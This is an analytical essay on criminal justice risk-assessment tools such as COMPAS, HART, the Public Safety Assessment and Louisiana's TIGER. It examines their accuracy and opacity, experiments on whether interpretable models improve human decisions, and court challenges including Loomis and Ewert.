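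ProPublica's other main finding doesn't depend on the regression. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. These figures compare scores with outcomes, so they hold however COMPAS calculates its scores, but they don't show what caused the unequal errors.

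Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, objected that the regression was badly specified. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the regression was meant to identify a relationship between race and high scores, not to predict who would reoffend. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a paper by criminologists, sides with the company and concludes that ProPublica failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

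### The argument about age

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) made the most specific challenge to the regression. The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violence score in which each year of age lowers the score by the same amount. If that were right, the lowest scores at each age should fall on a straight line, since the people with those scores have no other risk factors.

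The line turned out to be bent. Rudin and colleagues estimated how much each year of age lowers the violence score, before COMPAS converts it to a rating from 1 to 10:

| Age | Drop in violence score per year |
|---|---|
| Up to 21 | 0.205 |
| 22 to 34 | 0.070 |
| 35 to 47 | 0.040 |
| 48 and over | 0.026 |

ProPublica's regression put everyone under 25 in one group. By these estimates, the score falls by 0.92 between ages 18 and 24, nearly as much as the 1.09 drop between 25 and 45. Black defendants in Broward County tend to be younger than white defendants, as Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) note in an earlier version of the paper. If this is also true among defendants under 25, a regression that groups them together will count part of the effect of age as an effect of race.

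Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race. For the general score, adding race reduced the best method's typical error from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

That conclusion may be too reassuring. Adding race reduced the error in all eight published comparisons, by about 2% to 3%. A meaningful difference between groups can reduce the error only slightly, because most of the error comes from differences between individuals. By a rough calculation, a difference of about a quarter of a point between two equally large groups would produce a drop from 0.521 to 0.506. On the general score, that difference is larger than the effect of four years of age for a defendant under 33. It need not come from race itself, since the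 COMPAS questionnaire also covers work, education and drug use, and none of those answers were in the data.

ProPublica's regression is therefore weak evidence about how COMPAS works, and it could not support ProPublica's claim to have "isolated the effect of race". Black defendants may still have got higher scores than others with similar ages and records, which is closer to what ProPublica said in its defence.

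### What only the company can check

Northpointe representatives Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied in 2020. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes them as calling the guide's formula "clearly informal" and saying that a guide for practitioners was not the place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. This suggests that COMPAS may treat age nonlinearly. It also means that a court official who read the formula literally would have misunderstood the tool.

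The company's argument about the number of inputs was stronger. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, published in 2018 under the company's new name, states that most of the 137 questionnaire items assess people's needs and do not affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 23% of violence scores would use at least one wrong entry, compared with the 73% calculated earlier for 130 inputs.

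Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the link between criminal history and the general score became somewhat clearer. Their earlier finding that COMPAS barely depends on criminal history may have come partly from using the wrong data. Their reconstruction is a post-hoc explanation and, like ProPublica's, rests on assumptions that outsiders cannot verify.

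Some individual scores remain unexplained. Rudin and colleagues list a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery and battery on police officers, whose violence rating was 1, the lowest possible. Someone may have entered the wrong record, the software may have omitted part of his record, or the formula may produce that score even from correct data. Anyone with the formula and his questionnaire answers could find out which in minutes.

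Rudin and colleagues recount that a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not show that it had affected his score. Someone with access to the software could have settled this with a counterfactual, by entering the correct answer and seeing whether the score changed.

According to Jackson and Mendoza, every agency that uses COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues reply that the person being scored does not, a problem the Wisconsin courts faced in the Loomis case. Publishing the formula would settle how COMPAS uses age and whether it scored a particular person correctly, but not whether a court should hold it against someone that they have trouble finding a job that pays more than minimum wage, which is one of the questions on the form.

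### Durham's forest of 509 trees

HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool that Durham Constabulary used in custody decisions, was a black box because of its size. The force helped develop it and did not depend on a vendor's secret formula. According to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers worked on the project, the tool learned from 104,000 custody records and went into use in 2016.

HART was a random forest. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* reports that it used 34 facts about each person and that each of its 509 trees predicted low, moderate or high risk. UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending* reports 4.2 million decision points. That is an average of over 8,000 per tree, about twice as many as in the largest trees in the New South Wales study, which its researchers considered uninterpretable. An officer could report how many trees had predicted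 high risk but could not explain why they had.

The list of inputs still showed that HART used the first four characters of the postcode, though not ethnicity. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* adds that the force paid the data company Experian for profiles of postcodes. A 2017 study of HART had already warned of a feedback loop in which police concentrate on areas with high forecasts, find more offenders there, and make arrests that raise the next forecasts.

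People could object to the use of postcodes without any explanation of the forest, but they would have needed one to learn how much postcodes mattered. The force could have run each person through HART again with a different postcode and counted how many ratings changed. The public could then have learned whether postcodes changed the ratings of 1% of suspects or 20%, though the forest would still not have been interpretable.

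HART's accuracy was modest, at about 63% when researchers tested it on past cases, according to the University of Cambridge. In a later comparison on new cases, HART was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Both did better than the 33% expected from choosing among the three possible ratings at random, but HART made only 16 more correct forecasts per 1,000 people than the officers did.

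The project's defenders pointed out that officers are hard to understand too. They told Police Professional that each officer weighs facts differently, while HART applied the same rules to everyone. They also said that HART should only support or challenge an officer's judgement, not replace it. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, a study of HART, proposes ALGO-CARE, a checklist of legal and practical concerns for police forces to consider before they rely on such a tool.

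Consistency is a good reason to use a formula, but the formula need not be opaque, because a points table also applies the same rules to everyone. HART only advised officers, and when an officer disagreed with its forecast, the officer could not tell whether the forecast left out something relevant or reflected something the officer had missed. HART's lead of 1.6 percentage points gave the officer little reason to defer to it.

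Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. Police Professional reports that the force could not spare the resources to keep refining and updating the model to meet ethical and legal requirements. Each update could change any of HART's 509 trees, so anyone who had worked out how the old forest treated young suspects would have had to test the new one from scratch. With a points table, an official could have compared the old and new versions line by line.

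## Whether non-experts decide better with a model they can understand

A custody officer in Durham using a points table instead of HART could at least have seen which facts a forecast left out. Advocates of interpretable models often go further and assume that people must see how a model reached its prediction to use it well. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on online volunteers, judges and lawyers.

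The experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Understanding a model means being able to predict its output. Trusting it means accepting its predictions. Spotting its mistakes means rejecting the wrong predictions and keeping the right ones. Deciding better means that fewer people go to jail needlessly or come to harm. An officer could add up a points table correctly and still accept a total that is wrong because of a clerical error.

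An officer who reverses some of a tool's yes-or-no predictions improves on its accuracy only if more than half of the reversed predictions were wrong. Suppose the tool is right about 650 of 1,000 people, and the officer reverses 100 of its predictions at random. About 35 reversals correct a mistake and 65 create one, so accuracy falls from 65% to 62%. Understanding the tool improves accuracy here only if it helps the officer identify wrong predictions.

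### Bedrooms and bathrooms

The cleanest test of whether a readable model helps people used apartment prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 online volunteers in the United States to estimate what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. Most had help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two facts about the apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some saw the weights and others saw a black box. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

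Volunteers first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two weights came closest, while those who saw all eight did worse than those who saw none. Publishing a long formula can therefore leave people understanding a model less well than if it were hidden. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, found a similar pattern among 1,000 participants. They asked people to work out a model's prediction, and then how it would change if one input changed slightly. People made more mistakes when the model required more arithmetic steps, even though researchers usually consider all the models tested interpretable.

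Understanding the apartment model did not make people follow it more closely. Volunteers who saw two weights rated their confidence in the predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than those given a black box that used eight facts. But their own estimates were just as far from the model's. On ordinary apartments, volunteers with any version of the model did better than those without one, and would have done even better if they had copied its predictions.

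In a later experiment with 1,000 new volunteers, the researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model after seeing its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward a model's prediction. For example, if someone first puts a man's risk of reoffending at 30%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 45%, the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight of advice was about the same for the transparent model with two features and the black-box model with eight.

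The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Most surprisingly, volunteers who could see that weight stayed closer to the bad prediction than those with a black box, even though they had the information needed to notice the problem. The same thing happened when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, volunteers with no model made the best estimates and those with a clear model made the worst.

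The researchers suspected that the weights drew people's attention away from the apartment, and their later experiments support this. When volunteers estimated every price before hearing about the model, those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When an on-screen note marked an apartment as unusual, the disadvantage of the clear model almost disappeared.

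Criminal records can also have unusual features, like the third bathroom in the experiment. For example, a man may have ten convictions but have committed no offence for 20 years. A judge has far more training and far more at stake than a volunteer paid $2.50, and may well notice this. But the experiment undermines the assumption that people will notice a model's mistakes once they can see its formula.

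### Volunteers judging defendants

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, ran an experiment with criminal cases. They asked 1,156 online volunteers to read short profiles of 40 defendants each and estimate the chance that each would miss court or be arrested before trial. The tool was a black box, a set of boosted trees that used five facts and had an AUC of 0.66, about as good as the tools in American courts. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to one of six versions of the task:

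- no tool;
- the tool's risk estimate as a number;
- the same number, already filled in as the volunteer's answer;
- the volunteer's own estimate first, then the tool's, then a final answer;
- the tool's estimate with a list of the facts that had pushed it up or down;
- the tool's estimate, followed by news of what the defendant had actually done.

Volunteers earned more for better estimates. Each estimate's score was 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a defendant who missed court or was arrested and 0 for anyone else. An estimate of 50% therefore scores 0.75 whatever happens. The tool averaged 0.803, while the volunteers averaged 0.768 across all six versions of the experiment. Every version with the tool produced reliably higher scores than the version without it, except the one that told volunteers the outcomes. Volunteers did best overall when they made their own estimate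 before seeing the tool's.

The volunteers would have scored higher on average if they had all answered 30% every time. About 32% of the defendants in the sample missed court or were arrested, so that constant answer would have scored about 0.781. Much of the tool's benefit may have come from giving volunteers a sense of how common these outcomes were, which an agency could tell them in one sentence.

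The results still count against the strongest version of the argument for interpretability. Volunteers who saw only a black-box model's prediction made better estimates than volunteers who saw no prediction, so people can benefit from a prediction without understanding how the model produced it.

But in all the versions, volunteers misjudged how accurate they and the tool were, and did not rely on it more when it was performing well. A list of reasons did not fix this or stop volunteers from responding to the tool differently for Black and white defendants. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had found that volunteers were more easily moved to raise their estimates when the defendant was Black. A points table that omits race could have the same effect, because the bias comes from how people react to the score.

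*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four kinds of explanation. In the study, 782 volunteers predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, in 32 cases. They answered, saw the model's prediction, and answered again. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw one of the four kinds: which facts the model relied on in general, how much each fact contributed to this prediction, the most similar past cases, or a change that would have reversed the prediction. Another 561 people did the same for a subject few of them knew, identifying the main type of tree in a patch of forest.

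Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it only when it was right. When the task was about forests, many of the explanations did none of these things. When it was about reoffending, showing how much each fact contributed to the prediction helped most, while counterfactuals did not help people decide when to trust the model. Explanations may have helped more with reoffending because people felt they knew more about it, as 83% of participants in a pilot said they did. Feeling familiar with the subject did not make them experts, however, and volunteers in earlier studies were right about only 60–65% of defendants.

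People may find an explanation useful even when it doesn't improve their decisions. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared fixed explanations with interactive ones, which let people change the inputs and see how the prediction changed. Volunteers found the interactive explanations more useful in two recidivism tasks, but no type of explanation made their predictions better or worse. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan (2021) found that people tended to be more accurate when they saw a model's prediction, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation helped further. People could tell to some extent when the prediction was wrong, but explanations didn't make them better at it.

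Explanations do help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive writing, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. This may be because readers can check a suspicious phrase against their own sense of how people write. A volunteer who learns that three prior arrests raised a defendant's predicted risk has much less to check that claim against.

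Most of these experiments tested post-hoc explanations of a black box, so they provide little evidence about points tables or small trees. The apartment study did compare readable models with opaque ones, but not for a criminal justice decision.

### Showing people the errors instead

A legislator or police chief who chooses a tool may need to understand its mistakes more than its formula. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, built a display of such mistakes from ProPublica's COMPAS data. Users moved a slider to change the threshold for predicting reoffending and saw how many people the model would wrongly flag and how many reoffenders it would miss. They could also trade total errors against differences in errors between groups. In one set of models, cutting the gap in errors between Black and white defendants from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to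 1,651.

The researchers recruited 301 online volunteers and analysed the answers of 286. Each answered six questions, two of which were about these trade-offs:

| What the volunteers saw | People | All questions correct | Trade-off questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 107 | 63% | 37% |
| A chart with a dot for each defendant | 93 | 71% | 56% |
| The same numbers in sentences | 86 | 75% | 66% |

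Both displays clearly improved answers about trade-offs, and the sentences did at least as well as the chart. Neither display required anyone to follow how the model calculated a score. An agency could therefore explain the consequences of a threshold to its officials even if the model were a black box.

Understanding did not produce agreement or trust. Volunteers chose very different balances of errors. After using the display, 22% trusted the algorithm more and 25% trusted it less. One volunteer thought being right about 70% of the time was fairly good, and another lost trust because the error rate was so large. Both understood the figures, so the change in trust does not show that the display failed.

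Yu and colleagues also interviewed six people with long experience of the criminal justice system. All six quickly learned to use the display and answered the questions correctly. But the researchers had begun recruiting them at a conference on fairness in machine learning, so they were hardly typical of the people who use risk scores. The experiment also tested only understanding, not whether anyone would make better decisions about defendants.

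### Eight judges and a public table of points

Professionals may behave differently from volunteers. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) watched eight American state judges think aloud as they worked through realistic bail cases. The judges had an average of 16 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment.

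That tool is about as readable as any in use. It takes nine facts about the defendant and the charge, gives each a whole number of points, and converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags a high risk of violence. Each jurisdiction writes its own table for turning the scores into a recommendation, such as release with a monthly phone call.

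The judges paid more attention to the charge and the defendant's record than to the scores. One said of the recommendations, "I never look at these." Another accepted them when the score was very low or very high but went back to the individual facts when it was between 3 and 5. A third followed them because trainers had asked judges to do so while researchers evaluated the tool.

One judge objected to a score of 2 for new criminal activity because the defendant was 20 or younger and had no record. The judge thought the tool must be counting the present charge, but Yacoby and colleagues think the extra point probably came from the defendant's age. The public table would have settled this in seconds, but the judge had evidently not learned how the tool worked, despite regularly receiving its scores. Even when a model is interpretable, busy people may not take the time to understand it.

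After each decision, the researchers showed the judge counterfactual explanations, such as the recommendation the tool would have made if the defendant had missed one fewer hearing. At first the judges thought the defendant's record had changed, and some altered their decisions. When they learned the changes were hypothetical, they ignored the explanations.

The researchers gave the last four judges more training, including a live presentation with examples of how to use the explanations. Nearly all of them could then explain what a counterfactual was, but they still treated the counterfactuals as facts about the defendant and then set them aside. One of the eight judges said that a large jump in the recommendation after a small change would raise doubts about "the underlying math".

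Yacoby and colleagues trace this to legal training, which teaches lawyers to ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, not what score a formula would have given a defendant with a different past. The judges' response was also fairly reasonable, since learning how sensitive a score is should not change a decision that barely relies on it. The initial confusion is more worrying, because a judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction for a real one could jail someone for it.

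Eight judges are too few to show how common these habits are. What people say while researchers watch may also differ from what they do in court, so we need records of real decisions.

### Risk scores in court

Virginia gives judges a risk score at sentencing, calculated from a worksheet of points. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score. But judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

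The main reason was age. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, so the tool rated them as higher risk, but judges kept giving them lighter sentences because they considered young people less to blame. The judges may have understood the prediction perfectly well, but they disagreed about what to do with it. If they had followed the recommendations strictly, the largest change would have been relatively more imprisonment for young defendants.

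This also complicates the earlier evidence that judges respond to "noise". A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may look bad at prediction but be deliberately pursuing another aim. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, argue that many public decisions require balancing risk against other goals, so more accurate predictions need not lead to better decisions. A score could even make decisions worse by drawing attention to risk and away from those other goals.

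Risk scores need to be tested as drugs are, and a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, came close to doing this. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. Seeing it made little difference to the judge's decisions overall. A later analysis compared those decisions with what defendants later did, and found that the tool had not significantly improved the judge's choices about cash bail. Automatically following the tool's recommendations would have led to worse decisions than the judge made alone.

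The tool is a public table of points, so opacity cannot explain the result. The trial shows that a readable tool does not guarantee better decisions. Readability may still help, but the trial did not test this because the judge never used an opaque version of the same tool.

Other courts have had similar experiences. Green and Chen cite research in Kentucky and Virginia, where risk assessments did not produce a lasting increase in pretrial release because judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and relied on the tool less over time. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania largely ignored a sentencing tool. The most common reason, according to the researcher's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was that they did not find it particularly helpful. After campaigners persuaded the state's sentencing commission to remove the risk scores from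 what judges saw, the tool only encouraged judges to order more information about defendants at low or high risk.

These judges did the opposite of what critics of algorithms often fear, which is that people will accept a machine's output without checking it. This tendency, called automation bias, may be easier to find among Spanish police, who answer a set of questions about each domestic violence case. A system called VioGén turns the answers into a risk rating, which guides how police protect the victim. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that officers kept the automatic rating in about 95% of cases.

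Officers may keep 95% of ratings because of automation bias, but they would also do so if they had good reason to agree with them. They also supply the answers used to produce the rating, so it already reflects some of their judgement. To test for automation bias, the police would have to plant known errors in training cases and count how many the officers caught, or follow real cases and check whether the changed ratings predicted violence better than the originals. Overrides by judges need the same check, because the override rate alone does not show whether people trust a rating blindly or judge it well.

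### A tool that lawyers asked for and left unused

In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) offered public defenders software that predicted a client's likely sentence, which could help them advise the client on whether to accept a plea bargain. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in a quiz the algorithm predicted sentences more accurately than they did. Yet the lawyers used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentencing.

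Interviews suggested several reasons. Lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would help. Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also reduced trust. Some lawyers distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had about the case, even though it was more accurate than their intuition.

This last objection is similar to the argument for letting judges adjust a points table for facts it leaves out. With a readable model, lawyers could have seen which facts were missing, but it is hard to say whether they would then have used the software more or less. Seeing the missing facts might have helped them correct the forecast, or confirmed their suspicion that the software left out what mattered.

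Interpretability would have done little about the other obstacles. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 public defence professionals for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* and described overwhelming caseloads and scarce resources. A lawyer in that position may not open another program, however easy it is to understand. The National Institute of Justice's warning about accurate tools that go unused therefore applies to interpretable ones too.

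### What training and presentation can add

Asking people to make their own estimate before they see the tool's is the most promising change. It gave the best results in Green and Chen's experiment, and in the apartment study it seemed to help people with a clear model notice its mistakes. It would take a custody officer a few seconds. But Wang and Yin's volunteers also answered first, and most explanations still helped them little. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, point out that studies differ in whether people decide before seeing the advice and in how researchers measure trust, which makes their results hard to compare.

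An agency can also point out the cases in which a model is likely to fail. A note such as "this person's last conviction was 20 years ago, which is rare in our data" should be more useful than a full list of weights, if the result with unusual apartments also holds for recidivism. An agency can write such a note for a black box too, though it is easier when someone can see which facts the model doesn't use.

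Training works better for some kinds of understanding than for others. Volunteers learned about trade-offs between errors from a simple display. Judges learned what a counterfactual was but found no use for it. Telling volunteers how each case had turned out did not reliably improve their estimates, perhaps because one outcome is weak evidence of whether an estimate of 30% was reasonable. A yearly table showing an officer how often people in each risk group reoffended, and how the officer's own overrides turned out, might be better feedback.

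The recommendation attached to a score can matter as much as the score. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, judges kept receiving the same risk predictions, but the recommendations attached to them changed, and the judges' bail decisions changed too. A court that publishes its points table but not how it turns points into recommendations therefore omits something that affects decisions.

Volunteers benefited from a number with no explanation, so people don't always need to see how a model reached a prediction to use it well. It remains plausible that they use predictions better when they can follow the model, at least if the model is short, but this has little direct support. People can work out what a short model will predict, but nobody has shown that this makes police officers or judges better at deciding whom to release or protect.

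A police force could cheaply test whether officers decide better with a model they can understand. In a set of training cases, every officer would first make their own estimate and then receive a score from the same points table. Half would see the table's individual lines, and half would see only the total. Some cases would contain a wrong entry or a fact that the table omits. If officers who saw the lines caught more of those errors without wrongly changing more correct scores, the force would have the evidence that is missing. Researchers have begun to run trials of risk scores with professionals other than judges. Ramos Maqueda (2025), in *Algorithms and Legal Decisions*, registered a trial with public prosecutors in the Czech Republic that also examines whether it matters if the information is private or public.

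## Challenging a risk score in court

Fair treatment is a reason to want a risk score people can follow, even if trials found that officers and judges decide no better with one. When a state keeps someone in prison partly because of a prediction, that person should be able to answer the reasons for it, which requires seeing and understanding those reasons. This applies even when the score is accurate, just as a guilty defendant still has a right to hear the evidence.

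The argument also means that defence lawyers need to understand the model. A lawyer whose client may go to jail because of one line in a table has much more reason to study the score than the American judges who thought aloud about bail cases, since those judges barely used it. But lawyers with heavy caseloads may not have time to study it.

A judge has to state reasons for a sentence, and a higher court can reject them, even though nobody can inspect how the judge weighs the facts. If one of those reasons is a number from a secret formula, the defendant has little basis for challenging it.

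### Four kinds of objection

Take a 25-year-old man in Broward County with two points on the three-line table, one for his age and one for a charge in the last three years, and so an estimated risk of 50%. His lawyer could object in four ways:

| Objection | Example | What the lawyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| An input is wrong | The earlier charge was 37 months ago, so he has one point and a risk of 27% | His court record |
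| The formula is unfair | He cannot help being 25 | The list of facts and points |
| The score is not valid for people like him | He grew up abroad, and nobody has tested the table on immigrants | Outcomes for a large group of immigrants |
| The court is misusing the score | A 50% risk of any new charge, however minor, does not justify jail | The court's reasons |

An interpretable model helps defendants most when they challenge wrong inputs or unfair formulas. Even with a simple model, someone has to collect data on immigrants to find out whether it is valid for them. A court can also misuse a score that everyone understands.

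In prison, an input may be out of date rather than wrong. Catalan prisons are supposed to reassess every prisoner with RisCanvi every six months, but Singh and Castillo found longer gaps in most prisoners' records. A rating could therefore predate a course or drug treatment that the prisoner has finished.

### The Loomis case

The best-known challenge to a risk score is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS charts that rated him a high risk on all three scales, which covered pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

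The same report to the judge stated that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited "the risk assessment tools", along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when refusing probation. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five years under supervision.

Loomis argued that using COMPAS had violated his right to due process, for three reasons:

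- He could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret.
- COMPAS compares a person with a group, so he had not received an individual sentence.
- COMPAS takes gender into account.

The court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence. It answered the secrecy argument by pointing out that Loomis had received the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as past arrests, and could have corrected any mistakes. The report let him challenge wrong inputs but not an unfair formula. He could confirm that police had arrested him 12 times, but could not find out how much those arrests had raised his score.

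The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. It thought a judge could still reach an individualized sentence by weighing the score against the other information in the case, and noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases. But those cases are hard to identify without knowing what the formula has already counted.

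Secrecy also affected the argument about gender. Loomis thought COMPAS might treat being male as a risk factor, while the state said the tool only compared each person with others of the same sex. The court did not establish who was right. It decided that using gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on gender. If COMPAS had been a public table of points, both sides could have looked up how it used gender before the hearing.

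The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also give other reasons that would support the sentence independently. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge about five things:

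- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, a dispute covered earlier.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Tools also need regular checks as populations change.
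- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether supervision in the community is safe but not when deciding whether to send the defendant to prison, and these are nearly the same decision when prison is the alternative to supervision.

Requiring independent reasons also makes a score's influence difficult to prove. The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. If that is true, the score neither harmed Loomis nor helped the court, but Loomis had no way to show if the judge was wrong.

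The warnings caution judges, but a judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk posed by minority defendants still does not know how much to adjust a score, if at all. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so it did not decide whether the Constitution allows courts to rely on scores calculated by a secret method.

### One disputed answer

Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner who found a mistake on his COMPAS form, had the opportunity that the Wisconsin court considered sufficient, because he could see the answers and say which one was wrong. He disputed the assessor's "yes" to whether he had notable disciplinary problems in prison, but he could not show the parole board how much that answer affected his score.

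A legal right to have the score recalculated with the disputed answer changed would have solved this problem without disclosing the formula. But a prisoner would still need to see how much weight the formula gives discipline to argue that it is too much.

### Testing the tool on people like the defendant

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving a life sentence, challenged five tools that the Canadian prison service used to assess prisoners' risk and psychology. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people, and this lack of evidence was a bigger problem in the case than the tools' formulas.

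The Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the service had broken the law. A statute required it to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate, and it had known about concerns over the tools for years without doing the research to resolve them. The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The decision still helps prisoners because it makes the service responsible for testing its tools, which requires data on the outcomes of hundreds of people that no prisoner could gather.

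One of the five tools, the Static-99, is a published table of ten items for assessing sex offenders. Ewert's lawyers could read the whole table but could not determine from it whether its scores were accurate for Indigenous men. The Wisconsin court lacked similar evidence about COMPAS and required only a warning.

A model of domestic violence reoffending in New South Wales flagged Indigenous offenders far more often than their reoffending rate seemed to justify. Singh and Castillo report that an outside audit of RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalonia, found that its false positive rates differed significantly between nationals and foreigners. Agencies could make such disparities much easier to challenge by publishing error rates for each group every year.

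### The trade secret defence

Companies keep formulas secret so that competitors cannot copy them. An agency might also argue that people who knew how a score worked could manipulate it, for example by lying about their jobs in an interview. That concern is reasonable for answers nobody checks, but knowing the formula would not let defendants change their age or court record.

Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that intellectual property law now sometimes prevents people from defending their civil rights, and that courts too often refuse defendants access to the software used against them. Because legislators have been slow to act, Katyal looks for remedies inside companies, such as codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. A whistleblower might expose a serious flaw in a tool, but a defendant with a hearing next week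 can't count on that happening in time.

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that a criminal court can order the company to show the risk score's formula to the defence and forbid the lawyers to pass it on. The defendant's expert can then examine the formula without revealing it to a competitor.

Idaho went further in 2019 with a statute on pretrial risk assessment tools. It gives the public access to the documents and data that developers used to build and validate a tool. A party to a criminal case can see all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score, and nobody can invoke trade secrecy to block this. However, the statute covers only pretrial tools, so a similar law would not have helped Loomis at sentencing or Rodríguez before the parole board.

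Idaho's law requires disclosure but not interpretability. Durham police could have complied with such a law by handing over HART's entire random forest. A wealthy defendant might pay an expert to test it, but most defendants could do nothing with it.

The trade secret defence is weakest when a public tool predicts about as well as the secret one. The three-line Broward County table, for example, was about as accurate as COMPAS. An agency that buys a secret formula when such a public tool exists takes away the defendant's ability to challenge the formula, with little or no gain in accuracy.

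### Louisiana's bar on parole

Since 1 August 2024, prisoners in Louisiana have needed a low-risk rating from a validated risk assessment tool to get parole, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024). The state uses a tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). Experts told ProPublica and Verite News that Louisiana is the only state that automatically rules out large numbers of prisoners for parole because of a risk score.

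Researchers at Louisiana State University developed TIGER from records of more than 100,000 people released over 15 years. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) puts its accuracy at "at least 80%", compared with 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced. About 42% of people returned to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right about 58% of the time. If the figures are comparable, the old tool was barely more accurate than that prediction, and TIGER was much more accurate than both.

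The formula is probably fairly simple, since the university's description of its work on related scores mentions logistic regression. But Calvin Alexander, a 70-year-old serving 20 years on drug charges, told ProPublica that prisoners had "no idea" how the scores worked.

Alexander is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair. He had learned a trade, taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk. A prisoner cannot change most of TIGER's inputs, including his crimes, work history, age at first arrest and past parole revocations. Alexander had violated parole about three decades earlier by drinking and staying out after curfew.

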